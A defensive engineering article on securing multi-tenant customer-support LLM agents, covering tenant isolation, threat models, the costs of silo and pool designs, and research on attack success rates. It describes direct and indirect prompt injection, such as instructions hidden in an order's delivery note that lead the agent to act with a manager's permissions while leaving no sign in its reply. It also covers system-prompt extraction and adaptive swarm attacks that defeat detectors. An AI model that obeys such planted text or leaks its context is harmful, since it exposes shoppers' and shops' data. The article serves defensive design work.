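# Securing LLM agents that serve many customers, some of them hostile

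## What a multi-tenant customer-facing agent is

A multi-tenant customer-facing agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. One company, the provider, builds and runs the agent for many customer organisations at once, called tenants. People outside the provider, called end users, talk to it. The program is an agent when the LLM's output includes requests to other software, such as to look up an order or send an email.

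For example, a provider might run one support agent for 200 online shops with a combined 100,000 shoppers a month. The agent can look up orders, change delivery addresses, refund up to $50, search help articles and send email. The shops are the tenants. The end users are the shoppers and any shop employees who use the agent, including one manager who runs three of the shops under a single login. Nobody vets the shoppers, and some will try to cheat, which is much less of a concern for a company whose agent serves only its own staff.

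### How the agent handles one request

When a shopper asks where her order is, the provider's software first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. The context contains the provider's general instructions, the shop's own instructions (such as its returns policy), the conversation so far, and a list of tools. A tool is a function the model can call, and the list gives each tool's name and arguments. The order lookup tool, for example, might take an order number.

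The model then produces either a reply or a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, stresses that the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request, ordinary software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's guide to function calling describes the same exchange. The application runs its code with the arguments it received, then sends the model the tool definitions, the original prompt, the tool call and the tool's output. With the order status in its context, the model can answer the shopper or ask for another tool, repeating the cycle until it produces a plain reply. Many providers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for publishing tools to a model, but the cycle is the same without it.

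The part of this loop that matters most for security is that the model fills in the arguments of each tool call, such as the order number and the shop. On an ordinary shop website, the shopper clicks on an order and a programmer's code fills these in. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about one production system for managing hotels, points out that an agent's tool-call arguments are a sample from a probability distribution that depends on everything in the context. The user does not choose them directly, and nobody can work them out from the user's identity. Anyone who can put text into the context therefore has some influence over what the tools do.

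### Two boundaries

The word "tenant" comes from software as a service. *SaaS Lens* (2022), a design guide from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a firm that offers its accounting service to other companies, each of which is a tenant. Microsoft's *Architect multitenant solutions on Azure* distinguishes tenants from users, since one tenant usually has many users. The provider has some choice over what counts as one tenant. According to Microsoft's *Tenancy models for a multitenant solution*, one customer may need several tenants if its divisions have different requirements, or if it wants to keep a test copy of the service separate from the live one.

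Some vendors use "multi-tenant" for a milder case. In Google Cloud's *Multi-tenant agentic AI system*, a reference design last reviewed in June 2026, the tenants are business units of one organisation, such as a retailer's electronics and home goods divisions. A leak between those divisions stays inside the company, whereas a leak between two of the 200 shops gives one company's customer data to another company, possibly a competitor. A provider serving separate companies should therefore check whether advice written for business units still applies.

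A provider in the shop example must enforce two boundaries. The first is between tenants, so a session at one shop must not bring up another shop's orders. The second is between end users of the same tenant, so a shopper must not see what her neighbour bought from the same shop. Enforcing the first does not enforce the second, because a database query that correctly returns only one shop's orders can still return the name and address of every shopper there. This is why AWS wants software to establish, after login, both who the user is and which tenant they belong to, which it calls a SaaS identity. Staff complicate both boundaries, because an employee may properly read all the orders in a shop, and a manager may do so in three shops.

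In a consumer service, there is no organisation between the provider and the person. Each account is its own tenant, so the boundary between tenants is also the boundary between users. In a post on its security blog, AWS still uses the concept of a tenant in this case, with one user per tenant. Family accounts are the usual exception, because the provider again has to tell apart several users within one account. Microsoft gives the example of a music service that treats individuals and families differently.

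### Entitlement and scope

A session is a continuous exchange between an end user and the agent. During a session, the software uses a credential, the proof of identity produced at login, to act. The entitlement is the full set of tenants and records that the credential allows access to. The scope is the part of the entitlement that applies to the current session or request.

For a logged-in shopper, entitlement and scope both cover only her own orders at one shop. The manager's entitlement covers three shops, but when she opens the agent from one shop's dashboard, the scope should be that shop alone.

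The difference decides how much a successful attack can take. Baig and colleagues consider the common design in which a tool accepts a tenant's identifier as an argument and the software checks that the user is entitled to that tenant. Writing E(p) for the set of tenants that user p is entitled to, and Rows(t) for the data of tenant t, they give the data within an attacker's reach as

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every tenant t in E(p).

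If an attacker gains influence over the agent while the manager is working in one shop, all three shops are exposed, because she is entitled to all three and the check passes each time. In the hotel system, most users had small entitlements, but a few operators of large portfolios had much bigger ones, and those few determine the worst case. If the shop provider's tools query the database under one account that can read everything, and no software compares the request with the user's own entitlement, the set in the formula grows from three members to 200.

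The two words are worth keeping apart even where the literature does not distinguish them. The security goal that Baig and colleagues call "scope confinement" requires only that results stay within what the user is entitled to see. An agent would meet this goal even if it answered the manager's question about one shop with data from another of her shops.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent. For example, a shopper might claim in the chat to be the shop's administrator and tell the agent to list the latest orders.

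Prompt injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads. Suppose someone places a small order and fills the delivery-note field with instructions addressed to the agent. When the manager later asks the agent to summarise the day's orders, the lookup tool returns the note and it enters the model's context. If the model follows the instructions, the agent acts with the manager's permissions, even though the attacker took no part in that session and never had the manager's password. Emails, support tickets and suppliers' PDF files can carry the same kind of text, and reading them is part of a support agent's job.

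Both forms work because instructions and data reach the model through one channel. The provider's rule that the agent may discuss only the current shop is text in the same context as the attacker's text. Developers train models to give the provider's instructions priority, so Baig and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say the two compete on equal footing. But this training only makes injection succeed less often and cannot rule it out, so some attacks will still succeed against any provider with enough traffic.

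### The confused deputy

The underlying problem, known as the confused deputy, was named decades before LLMs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write files in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

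Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Patches did not help much. The compiler could not refuse all writes to other directories, because users had good reasons to request them, and a ban on writing to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference to a file that carries the permission to use it. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

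The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. It acts on a shopper's request but uses access that the provider gave it. If a shopper asks about someone else's order number, and the lookup tool runs under the provider's own database account, the database will return that order. This can happen without a break-in and with every component working as its programmers specified.

Baig and colleagues argue that an LLM makes a worse deputy than a compiler. It may make different choices given the same input, so passing a series of tests can bound how often it fails but can't show that it never will. It also can't reliably tell its principal's instructions from an attacker's. These problems weaken Hardy's remedy too, because a deputy with capabilities must still choose the right capability for each job. An agent that holds separate credentials for the manager's three shops can be persuaded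 to use the wrong one, which isn't possible if it holds a credential for only one shop.

### Silo, pool and bridge

Three terms describe how much the tenants share. In a silo, each tenant has its own resources, such as a separate database for each shop. In a pool, the tenants share resources, such as one table of orders with a column that names the shop. A bridge mixes the two. For example, the shops might share the agent and its tools while each keeps its own database.

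The terms "silo" and "pool" apply to single components as well as whole systems. AWS's *Agent deployment models* describes a provider with one agent in silos and two others in a pool. Under AWS's definition, even fully siloed tenants share a system for login, sign-up and operations. Which parts to share depends on cost and risk, but the places where things can go wrong are easiest to see in a pool, because nearly every component there handles more than one shop.

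### One order query in a pooled system

A logged-in shopper asks one of the 200 shops where order 1042 is and whether she can get a refund if it arrives late. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* advises providers to find every point where a request can reach a resource and check whether it crosses a tenant boundary there. On an ordinary website, that mostly means checking the database. An agent has more such points because it also uses memory, a knowledge store, tools and guardrails (filters on inputs and outputs). AWS's *Introducing and applying tenant context* lists all of these as parts that may need a version for each tenant. Data from different shops could mix at nine points while the agent handles this query.

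1. The provider's front end works out which shop and which shopper the message belongs to. Google Cloud uses a registry for this step. If the registry has a wrong entry, or the software trusts a shop name that the shopper can edit, every later step will work correctly for the wrong shop.

2. A server process opens the session. When one process serves many shops, a value left over from the previous request can attach another shop's identity or conversation to this one. AWS's *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), which promotes the company's own product, describes starting a small virtual machine for each session to reduce this risk.

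3. The software assembles the context, including the shop's instructions and anything the agent has stored about the shopper. Stored memory can sit at several levels, from a single session up to knowledge that all tenants share. A detail from one shop's conversation that ends up at the shared level can turn up in any of the other 199.

4. The model produces a call to the order lookup. All the shops use the same model, which by itself mixes nothing, because the model works from the present context. That changes if the provider has trained it further on the shops' conversations. The arguments of the call are the more pressing worry. If one of them names the shop, the model can name the wrong shop.

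5. The tool runs under some credential. In an order-information assistant from 2024, AWS's *Implementing tenant isolation using Agents for Amazon Bedrock in a multi-tenant environment* has the surrounding software generate credentials limited to one tenant and pass them along with the tenant and user identifiers. A tool that uses one account for all the shops leaves the whole burden to the next step.

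6. The database looks for order 1042. Each shop numbers its own orders, so dozens of shops may have an order 1042, and a query without a filter on the shop will find them all. A query that filters on the shop but not on the shopper keeps the first boundary and breaks the second, since anyone can type a different number.

7. The model asks for a search of the help articles, to answer the question about refunds. The search index holds the articles of all 200 shops and ranks them by how well they match the question. Another shop's refund policy may match better than the right one. For shared indexes, AWS recommends that software add the tenant filter to every search automatically.

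8. The results return to the context and the model writes its answer. A shared filter may check the answer for other tenants' data before it goes out. If the shopper also wants the details by email, the model supplies the recipient's address as an argument, and a wrong address sends the order outside the system.

9. The provider stores a trace, the record of the run with its prompts, tool calls and results. The trace holds a copy of whatever the earlier steps brought together, next to the traces of every other shop, and the provider's engineers can read it long after the session has closed.

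When the manager asks about order 1042, steps 5 and 6 can go wrong in a way that is harder to notice. Her credential covers three shops, so a database filter built from her full entitlement may return three different orders with that number. She is allowed to see all of them, but she asked about only one. If the model picks the wrong order and she approves a refund, the money goes to another shop's customer.

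## Writing the threat model when some users are hostile

The nine steps behind the answer about order 1042 show where one shop's data can mix with another's. A threat model is a document that also covers who might try to cause this mixing deliberately. In it, the provider lists what the system must protect (its assets), who might attack it, what each attacker can do, and which goals must hold even if the attackers do all of it.

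The shop agent's assets include the shoppers' names, addresses and orders. The shops also have money at stake, since a conversation can end in a refund of up to $50, and they have instructions and sales figures that competitors would like to read. The ability to send email is another asset, because a phishing message is more convincing when it comes from a shop's own address. The provider must also protect its database credentials, its traces, and its budget for running the model, since every message a stranger sends costs it money.

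*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) offers a convenient format for describing attackers by their position, knowledge, goal and persistence. For example, the person who hid instructions in the delivery note is outside the system, knows only what any customer can see, and wants to get data or trigger an action. The attack persists because the note stays in the orders table until somebody deletes it, and the instructions can work again whenever an employee asks for a summary.

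### The attackers

An anonymous visitor uses a shop's chat window without logging in. He can type anything and restart the conversation as often as he likes, and the provider knows little about him beyond a network address. He should be able to get help articles and the shop's public policies, but no information about any order.

A paying user who attacks another user has a real order and a valid login. She may want her former partner's new address. She knows his name, and she can guess roughly what his order number looks like from her own. All the data she asks for belongs to the shop she is logged into, so only the boundary between end users can stop her.

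A shop may also sign up to read a competitor's orders. It has many more ways to attack than a shopper does. It writes its own shop instructions, which the provider's software puts into the context as instructions, and help articles that go into the shared search index. It can create any number of fake shoppers. It can also test attacks on itself for weeks without anyone complaining, then attack other shops with whatever worked. A provider that lets shops sign up with a credit card should trust them no more than it trusts shoppers.

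A user can cheat the shop while asking only about her own order. She might falsely claim that a parcel never came, or that an employee promised her a second refund. She passes every identity check and no data crosses a tenant boundary, so tenant isolation doesn't prevent the loss. Stopping her requires limits, enforced in code, on what the agent may grant.

The outsider who plants text, in a delivery note or an email to the support address, can't see the agent's reply. He has to make the agent either take an action, such as changing a delivery address, or send him data through a tool. The provider can't count on the shop manager to notice, because the agent's reply may give no sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which an attack usually counted only if it also left no sign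 in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a planted marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary.

Finally, a thief may have an honest user's password. Because the credential is valid, the thief can reach everything the account can, which in the manager's case is three shops. The logs will record the thief's actions under the honest user's name. No security goal can require that such a thief read nothing, but the provider can limit what each session can reach and ask for fresh proof of identity before high-stakes actions.

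These roles combine easily. A hostile tenant can pose as a shopper, and a cheat can plant text.

The provider should also write down what it assumes attackers cannot do. Baig and colleagues exclude an attacker who can forge the login system's signatures, obtain database credentials, run code on the server or change its source, since someone with those powers would have little need for the agent. But some other part of the company has to prevent each of these attacks, and if nobody there knows that, the provider has no basis for excluding them.

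### Goals that must hold anyway

The shop provider might set four goals:

1. A session never returns a record from a shop outside its scope.
2. A shopper's session never returns another person's record, even from the same shop.
3. The agent never makes a change that the same user could not have made through the shop's website under the shop's rules.
4. Order data goes only to the user in the session or to an address already on file for that order.

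Ordinary code can enforce all four, and a tester can check them without knowing why the model behaved as it did. "The agent ignores malicious instructions" doesn't belong on the list, because nobody knows how to guarantee it.

In their table of attacks, Baig and colleagues include a useful column listing the layer that must fail for each attack to succeed. For example, a user's forged header claiming another identity works only if the gateway fails to remove it. If an entry reads "the model must be fooled", the provider is missing a control.

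### The working assumption

The goals don't specify how much control an attacker can gain over the model. The provider should design as though a hostile user can read everything in the context and control every tool call, including its arguments.

A user can steer an agent's tool calls because those calls depend on the context, and the user writes part of it. Training makes each attempt less likely to work, but the user chooses the wording and the number of attempts, so the provider has to expect that somebody will eventually obtain any call the model can produce.

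A user can learn whatever is in the model's context, because the model can repeat, translate or summarise it in a reply. A filter that blocks an exact phrase will miss the same content in another language. An outsider who plants text in the context can steer the model but sees nothing unless a tool sends it to him. Tools that send data out are therefore especially dangerous in any session where the model also reads strangers' text.

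Baig and colleagues build the same assumption into their threat model. Their attacker controls the context and every tool call, holds a valid login with few rights, and sees everything the tools return. They call this "deliberately maximal", and keep it even though in some of their 373 trials the agent never asked for another tenant's data. They reason that if a defence works even when the attacker fully controls the agent, evidence that taking control is difficult adds nothing to it.

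The assumption is meant as a test to run on each design decision, not as a description of what usually happens, since most attacks fail. For example, if the order lookup returns a full customer record when the shopper only needs a delivery date, the provider should ask what happens when she reads the rest of the record.

The assumption also has a limit, because some decisions can't move into code. For example, an agent may have to judge whether a shopper's story about a broken vase is believable. Once the shopper has steered the agent, it will accept the story, and the provider can only cap the loss.

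### What belongs in a system prompt

The system prompt is the part of the context that holds both the provider's general instructions and the current shop's instructions. Under the working assumption, every user can read it.

There is direct evidence that determined users can extract system prompts. *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, a poster by Akdag at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes an authorised test of a live support chatbot. Using a browser, with no login or special software, the tester obtained the complete system prompt and the definitions of the internal tools. *Just Ask* (2026) automated the extraction with an agent that learns from its own attempts, and reports success against all 41 commercial models it tried. That figure depends on the study's own consistency score, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with the true prompts. A third paper's main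 result is stated in its title, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026).

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) gives some evidence to the contrary. An existing extraction attack recovered less when the system prompt was longer and more structured, and less still when software processed the output before the attacker saw it. A long prompt behind a filter is therefore harder to copy word for word. But an attacker who wants a password needs only one line of the prompt. The study also drew its data from public collections of leaked system prompts.

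The system prompt should contain nothing that would cause harm if disclosed. Passwords and access keys belong on the server that runs the tool. If the shop wants an employee to review refunds above a certain amount, code should enforce the threshold, so that a shopper who learns the figure gains little. Discount codes should stay out of the prompt until the shop announces them.

In a multi-tenant agent, the prompt must also contain no data from other tenants, which can get in in less obvious ways. A developer may put the policies of all 200 shops into one prompt and tell the model to apply the right one, or may paste in conversations from a real shop, names included, as examples of good answers. The software should load only the current shop's text, and the example conversations should be fictional.

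An internal agent needs less protection against most of these threats. An employee who extracts its system prompt learns how the employer set up a tool, which is rarely useful to an attacker. Putting a password in the prompt would still be a mistake.

The same rule covers everything else in the context, such as stored memories and tool results. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, moved in this direction in 2026. It expanded the "System Prompt Leakage" category in its list for LLM applications into "Hidden Context Exposure", according to the security vendor Akamai.

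### The arithmetic of repetition

Designing for total control may look excessive if the model resists 999 attacks out of 1,000. The trouble is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the expected number of successes is one.

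The shop provider would face a thousand attempts in a month if one in 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly shoppers is hostile and each of those 100 people tries ten times. Over a year it should expect about 12 successes. A model ten times as resistant lowers the chance of at least one success to about 10% in a month, but it is still 70% over a year. With the original model, an internal agent with a single hostile employee who tries ten times in a year faces a risk of about 1%.

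The 0.1% rate is not pessimistic. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an indirect injection benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 was the most robust model. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%.

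The formula can overstate the risk because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of an older model by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual figures are lower probably because 4.7% is an average over some tasks where attacks succeed easily and others where they hardly ever do. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, and those successes came from only 13 of 37 scenarios. A provider can't tell in advance which of its own tools resemble those 13.

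Across all the competition's scenarios, the number of successful attacks on each of the 13 models rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

### When attackers adapt or automate

Attackers also learn, so the formula underestimates the risk. Many developers have tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In the automated attacks, software repeatedly proposes attack texts, scores how close each came to succeeding, and revises the best ones.

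Under adaptive attack, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them change the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed list of attacks succeeded against these as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate detectors that scan text for signs of an attack, three failed more than 90% of the time and the best failed 71% of the time. In a parallel contest, over 500 people together broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69%.

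Nasr and colleagues tested the detectors under conditions that favoured the attacker. Their software could see each detector's confidence score, which no shopper would see, and they set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail at all. One defence runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears again. The search beat it 95% of the time with information about how the defence worked, and still 76% of the time without it. The researchers still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because detectors stop careless attackers, who are probably the majority in a shop's chat window.

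Models have improved since. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, tested seven recent ones. In each of 100 artificial scenarios, the model had a task to do and the attacker tried to make it call an unrelated tool with exact arguments. The attacker was a swarm of 16 AI agents that shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, these were the results:

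| Model under attack | Scenarios it withstood for 150 attempts | Scenarios it withstood for all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The results depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. Gemini 3.7 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 79% of scenarios when the swarm ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 31% when it ran on Argon. A provider's test results therefore go out of date when attackers get a better model, even if the agent hasn't changed.

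The report also compares attacks with and without saved strategies, which matters even more for a provider with many tenants. When the swarm started with no stored strategies and saved none, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts in 35% of the scenarios. When the swarm saved what worked and used it on later scenarios, that fell to 5%. Dziemian and colleagues saw the same kind of reuse among people, with one attack template, slightly changed, working in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 200 shops use the same agent, so an attack that works at one shop will probably work at the others, and the 0.1% chance of success no longer applies to the second attempt.

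Kurakin and colleagues tested their own company's models, among others, with Google's surrounding defences switched off. The attack goals were also harmless, so a model could not recognise them as dangerous and refuse. With the defences on, in a smaller test with a weaker attacker, the swarm's method broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts each. This is much better for the defender, though 25 attempts is not many.

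The best case for relying on the model comes from Claude Opus 5, which the Google team did not test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says Anthropic reports no successful attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios. In another Anthropic test, with the surrounding safeguards off, the reported success rate was 3.70%, down from 31.5% for the previous Opus model. These are a developer's figures for its own product, and results vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but on a system with a graphical interface 57.1% of attacks got through by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. A shop's support agent runs in neither setting, so the provider has to measure how often attacks succeed against its own agent.

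Laboratory rates also give little evidence of how often criminals try. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP ranked prompt injection first in August 2026, although recorded incidents were relatively few. The shop provider may go a long time without a serious attack. It can't control how often attackers try, but it can decide how much a successful attack would reach.

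### How an internal agent differs

A company whose agent serves only its own staff may need fewer controls, even if it uses the same model with the same weaknesses.

| | Internal single-tenant agent | Multi-tenant customer-facing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The employer knows who each user is and issues the account | An email address or payment card, and sometimes nothing |
| Accountability | One account for each named employee | One person may hold many accounts under false names |
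| Number of attempts | A few hundred staff, few of them hostile | 100,000 shoppers a month, plus any scripts they run |
| Ability to punish | Warning, dismissal or a lawsuit | Closing an account that the user can replace in minutes |
| Value of data beyond the user's own rights | Colleagues' records and company plans | The customers and sales of 199 other shops, including competitors |

But employees can be malicious too, and thieves steal their passwords. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in the Model Context Protocol, lists insiders as attackers who can reach confidential data through legitimate agents whose tools have too much access. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* cites the network company Cisco as saying that identity-based attacks made up 60% of its incident-response cases in 2024.

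The objection invalidates part of the table. The first two rows don't hold for a stolen account, because the company knows who owns the account but that person did nothing. Punishment fails against a stolen account for the same reason. It still deters a malicious employee who wants to keep the job, but not one who is leaving anyway. The table never applied to an outsider who plants text, because an internal agent that reads incoming email is as exposed to him as the shop agent is.

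A thief with one employee's password can run a script as easily as a shopper can, but the thief's attempts are easier to detect and stop. In a company of 300 people, 1,000 strange messages from one accountant stand out, while ten messages from each of 100 shoppers look like normal traffic. The company can also suspend the accountant's login and phone her, which does little harm if the alarm was false.

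The last row still holds in full. An internal agent with no access to other companies' customer records can't leak them, even if an attacker controls it completely. A leak between departments is also the company's own problem, whereas a leak between shops harms businesses and shoppers who had no say in how the provider built the agent. The protections an internal agent needs therefore depend on the data it can reach. An agent that can reach payroll records needs limits in code much like the shop agent's, but an instruction in the system prompt may be enough for one that can reach only the staff handbook.

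## Deciding which infrastructure tenants may share

A provider can limit how far a successful attack reaches by giving tenants separate machines and services. An internal agent seldom needs this separation. It can run as one process with one cache, because any data it mixes up belongs to the same company. A provider serving 200 shops has to decide, for each component, whether to give each shop its own copy (silo) or have the shops share one (pool). A later section covers databases, which need the same decision but also have their own protections.

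### Endpoints, processes, sandboxes and caches

The model endpoint is the network address where the provider's software sends the context and gets back the model's output. Sharing an endpoint doesn't by itself mix the shops' data, as long as nobody trains the model on their conversations. But the shops also share its capacity, so a busy shop can slow down a quiet one, and there may be a shared cache behind the endpoint.

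The agent process is the program that assembles the context and passes tool calls to the tools. When shops share a process, the main danger is that data left over from one shop's session ends up in another's.

Some agents also run code that the model writes, for example to chart a shop's monthly sales. A sandbox is a closed environment for running such code. The provider should assume that a hostile user controls every tool call and therefore also writes this code. If two shops use one sandbox at the same time, a stranger may be running programs in the same environment as their files.

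A cache stores earlier results for reuse. The simplest kind stores whole replies and returns one when a similar question arrives. If the provider stores these replies without recording which shop and shopper each one belongs to, a shopper who asks "Where is my order?" can receive somebody else's delivery address. Another kind stores the model's intermediate computations and leaks information less obviously, through response times.

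| Component | What a separate copy isolates | Main cost of separating | What one mistake in a shared copy exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint | Capacity, and any cache behind it | Reserved hardware that is often idle | Replies that reach the wrong shop |
| Agent process | Memory and leftover values | More processes to update and monitor | Current sessions of every shop on that process |
| Code sandbox | Files and running programs | Start-up time and memory | Files and credentials inside the sandbox |
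| Cache | Stored replies, and timing | Repeated computation | Other shops' replies, or signs of what they sent |

Silos don't prevent bugs, and because all 200 copies run the same code, a bug that shows one shopper another's order exists in every copy. An attacker who takes over the system that installs updates can also compromise all 200 shops.

*How Axonius built secure multi-tenant AI agents on Bedrock AgentCore* compares the pool, bridge and silo options for the agent process on AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. Employees of AWS and its customer Axonius wrote the post, which HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted. In the pool, all tenants share one runtime, the environment in which the agent's process runs. The agent's code reads the tenant from the user's signed token and directs each tool call accordingly, so one bug in that code can breach the boundary between tenants. The bridge keeps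 the shared runtime but sends every tool call through a gateway, which checks the call against fixed rules and exchanges the user's token for short-lived credentials that work for one tenant only. If the agent's code picks the wrong tenant, the gateway should refuse the call. In the silo, each tenant has its own runtime, and AWS's permission system controls who may call it.

The bridge has many more parts to configure than the other two designs. In the silo, each new customer has to wait while the provider sets up a runtime, and AWS allows 1,000 agents per account unless the provider asks for more.

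### What 200 shops would cost

The prices in this example are invented. Suppose a separate stack, with its own agent process, sandbox, cache and database, costs $300 a month to run however little traffic it gets, plus $100 a month in staff time. One pool big enough for all the shops costs $6,000 a month to run, plus $4,000 in staff time. Model usage adds $5,000 a month in every design, because shoppers ask the same questions whichever design is used. Five of the shops are pharmacies whose contracts require separate systems.

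| Design | Monthly cost (invented) | Average per shop | Most shops that one bad query can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 separate stacks | 200 × $400 + $5,000 = $85,000 | $425 | 1 |
| One pool | $10,000 + $5,000 = $15,000 | $75 | 200 |
| Pool for 195 shops, five separate stacks | $10,000 + 5 × $400 + $5,000 = $17,000 | $85 | 195 |

The mixed design costs $2,000 more than the pool, which the provider can recover by charging $400 to each of the five pharmacies with the most sensitive data. A bad query in the pool can't reach their data. The other 195 pharmacies are no safer than before, so the provider still has to isolate tenants inside the pool just as carefully.

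Costs rise sharply if each stack also gets its own model endpoint. At an invented price of $5,000 a month for each endpoint's reserved hardware, 200 endpoints would cost $1 million a month, instead of a $5,000 usage bill. Five would cost $25,000, more than everything else in the mixed design combined. This is why a provider will usually separate the model endpoint last, if at all.

A regulated tenant doesn't always need its own stack, either. On its security blog, AWS describes using access policies to let tenants share infrastructure even when their traffic must stay on a private network. A call from a tenant's account to the shared agent goes through only if policies on both sides allow it. So the provider should ask what the pharmacies' contracts require before it builds five stacks.

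### Axonius

Axonius sells software that combines data from over 1,400 systems into an inventory of a customer's devices and security gaps. A leak would show an attacker which of the customer's machines lack protection. The company's agent, which was in preview in July, is intended for customers' security and IT staff (Axonius, 2026), who are less of a worry than anonymous shoppers.

Axonius already ran hundreds of separate customer environments, each with its own private network and databases. It chose to give each customer a separate agent runtime too, connected to that customer's network. When an employee asks a question, the customer's Axonius installation issues a short-lived signed token, and the runtime checks it before the model runs. The agent then queries the installation with the same token, so it gets only data that the employee could already see. According to the Axonius post,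 one customer's agent has no network path to another customer's data.

The post calls this a silo, but all customers share the same AWS model service, the same registry of program images and the network through which the runtimes reach AWS's services. The knowledge base separates tenants with a metadata filter. Each document carries a label, and searches return only documents with the right one. According to Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026), AWS notes that this kind of filter works at the application layer and recommends separate knowledge bases for stricter isolation. A failed filter would do little harm if the knowledge base held only product manuals, but the post also mentions tenant-specific data, and leaking that would be more serious.

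In October 2026, Axonius said that every customer has a private LLM instance running entirely within its own environment, as reported in Help Net Security's *Axonius AI Workforce pairs asset intelligence with automated action* (2026). This appears to conflict with the earlier post, in which the model runs in AWS's model service, outside the customer's network.

Both accounts come from companies promoting their products. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), the Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout argues that when one company supplies the infrastructure, the agent runtime and the security controls, customers need their own ways to test those controls.

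Axonius's choice also may not suit the shop provider. Axonius had already built the separate environments, so separate agents fitted its existing way of working. A provider that starts with one shared database would have to pay to build the separate environments too.

### A virtual machine for each session

A pool can still separate sessions, usually with containers or virtual machines. Containers on one computer share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code in one container reach the others. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and code inside it has to exploit a flaw in a much smaller layer of software than a kernel to get out. A microVM is a virtual machine stripped down so that it starts quickly enough for every session to have one. AWS sells microVMs both as part of AgentCore and separately as Lambda MicroVMs. InfoQ (2026) reports that Lambda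 MicroVMs start from a saved snapshot and can preserve a session's state for up to eight hours.

In AgentCore, each session has its own processor allocation, memory and files. When the session ends, AWS destroys the machine and clears its memory, so nothing left over from one shopper can reach the next. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* also lists what remains the provider's job:

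- AgentCore doesn't check which user a session belongs to. If the provider's software gives one shopper another's session number, she enters the other shopper's machine and can continue the conversation there.
- Any code in the machine can read the credentials that the agent runs under. If those credentials open every shop's orders, an attacker can read them all without ever leaving the machine.
- The provider decides which other services the machine can connect to.
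- A gateway in front of the agent gives no protection if callers can also reach the agent directly.

The shop agent calls only fixed tools, so a microVM would mainly protect it against leftover values, which careful programming can also prevent. If the provider adds a feature that runs model-written code, separate virtual machines become much more important.

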